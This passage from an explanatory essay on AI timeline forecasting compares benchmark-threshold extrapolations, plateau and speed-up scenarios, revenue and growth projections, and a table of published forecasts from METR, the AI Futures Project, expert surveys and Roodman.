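### Benchmarks, work and the economy

Forecasting when AI will reach a benchmark threshold is different from forecasting when it will be able to do most work or when economic growth will be much faster, and one curve is rarely enough for all three. METR's trend directly gives only a date for the benchmark threshold. A forecaster needs a further assumption to get from its computer-scored tasks to ordinary jobs.

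Tadepalli's other objection concerns this step. Faster AI research is evidence that AI research is becoming automated, but skills in other fields may require data that researchers can collect only slowly, so progress could level off between the two milestones. On that view, progress could follow a hyperbola in coding and still plateau in most other work, and METR's findings at Anthropic are not evidence against that plateau.

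Economic growth involves more delays, since companies have to adopt the technology and build whatever it needs. For this reason, Mowshowitz separates the arrival of a capability from its effects in the physical world. Deployment could still be fast, but a time-horizon chart doesn't show how fast it will be.

The AI Futures Project has extrapolated AI companies' revenue. In late 2025, the leading companies earned about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, close to the world's current annual output. This is ordinary exponential growth, not a singularity, but within about six years either growth would have to slow or AI would have to transform the whole economy. Growth slowed in all earlier fast-growing industries, but the team still gives the method some weight because AI could in principle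 do every kind of work.

### A plateau above the threshold

Logistic growth implies long timelines only if the ceiling is below the ability that matters, or barely above it. If the horizon starts out on the linear trend, doubling every 4.3 months, but levels off at a logistic ceiling of K years, it reaches the 125-year threshold later than the trend does. The delay is ln(K/(K - 125))/k months, where k is 0.161 a month.

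| Ceiling on the horizon | Date of a 125-year horizon |
| --- | --- |
| None | July 2032 |
| 1,000 years | August 2032 |
| 250 years | November 2032 |
| 130 years | March 2034 |
| 125 years or less | never |

With a ceiling at twice the threshold, AI reaches the threshold one doubling time later than it would with no ceiling. When ability itself has a ceiling, as in the saturating trend, growth slows over a wider range and the delay is longer, but a higher ceiling still means a shorter delay. Evidence that AI progress must eventually stop, such as the physical limits of computing, therefore supports late dates only if it also shows that the limit is low.

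Every complete path in the AI Futures Model eventually levels off, so its overall shape is an S-curve. In the model, the limits of intelligence slow progress somewhat but usually make little difference to when superintelligence arrives, because those limits lie beyond superintelligence.

### A faster exponential

A permanent speed-up can bring dates forward just as much as a singularity can. Suppose the horizon reaches one month in September 2028, as on the linear trend, and AI then speeds up progress tenfold, with no further acceleration. The 10.5 doublings from there to 125 years would take less than five months instead of 46, ending in early 2029. The quadratic trend, which accelerates forever, reaches 125 years only in December 2029. Even a steady 1.7-fold speed-up from September 2028 would bring the date forward from July 2032 to December 2030.

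On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 scored about 32 points higher than GPT-3.5, a gain that took OpenAI 41 months. At ten times the recent rate of 15 points a year, the same gain would take less than three months, leaving companies and governments much less time to test new models and adapt to them.

If economic output grew ten times as fast as it did in the 2010s, it would rise by 36% a year and double every 27 months. Good reasons to reject a singularity, such as a minimum generation time, do not by themselves rule out growth of this kind.

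### What the published dates refer to

Forecasts that seem to contradict each other often predict different events. Roodman's median of 2047, for example, is the year in which world output reaches infinity according to an equation fitted to 12,000 years of output data and no measurements of AI.

Survey questions about AI timelines concern abilities or jobs. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert answered 2050. The median superforecaster, from a group chosen for their record of accurate predictions, answered 2047. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the answers depended heavily on the wording. The median was 2047 for machines that outperform people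 at every task, but 2116 for full automation of every occupation.

| Forecast | Date | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI 2027's model, superexponential | January 2027 | Superhuman coder |
| AI 2027's model, exponential | September 2028 | Superhuman coder |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | probably 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | Automated Coder |
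| METR reanalysis, quadratic | December 2029 | 50% success on 125-year tasks |
| METR reanalysis, linear | July 2032 | 50% success on 125-year tasks |
| 2026 survey, superforecasters | 2047 | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations |
| 2026 survey, experts | 2050 | The same |
| Roodman | 2047 | Equation for world output reaches infinity |

The year 2047 appears in Roodman's model and in both surveys by coincidence, so the three forecasts do not confirm each other. The surveys and the AI Futures Project do disagree, but part of the gap arises because they address different questions. Beating top professionals in every such occupation requires success even in the one where AI progresses most slowly, while an Automated Coder needs to succeed only at coding, the field AI companies work on hardest.

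The experts also answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated it most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Advances the leaders expected within six months typically took between six and 18. The AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario and found a similar error. By early 2026, measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure the team later raised to about 75%. At that pace, the scenario's automation of coding would come in mid-2027 instead of at the start of the year. These checks cover less than two years, long enough to compare forecasts of the next few model releases but far too short to test a median of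 2047.
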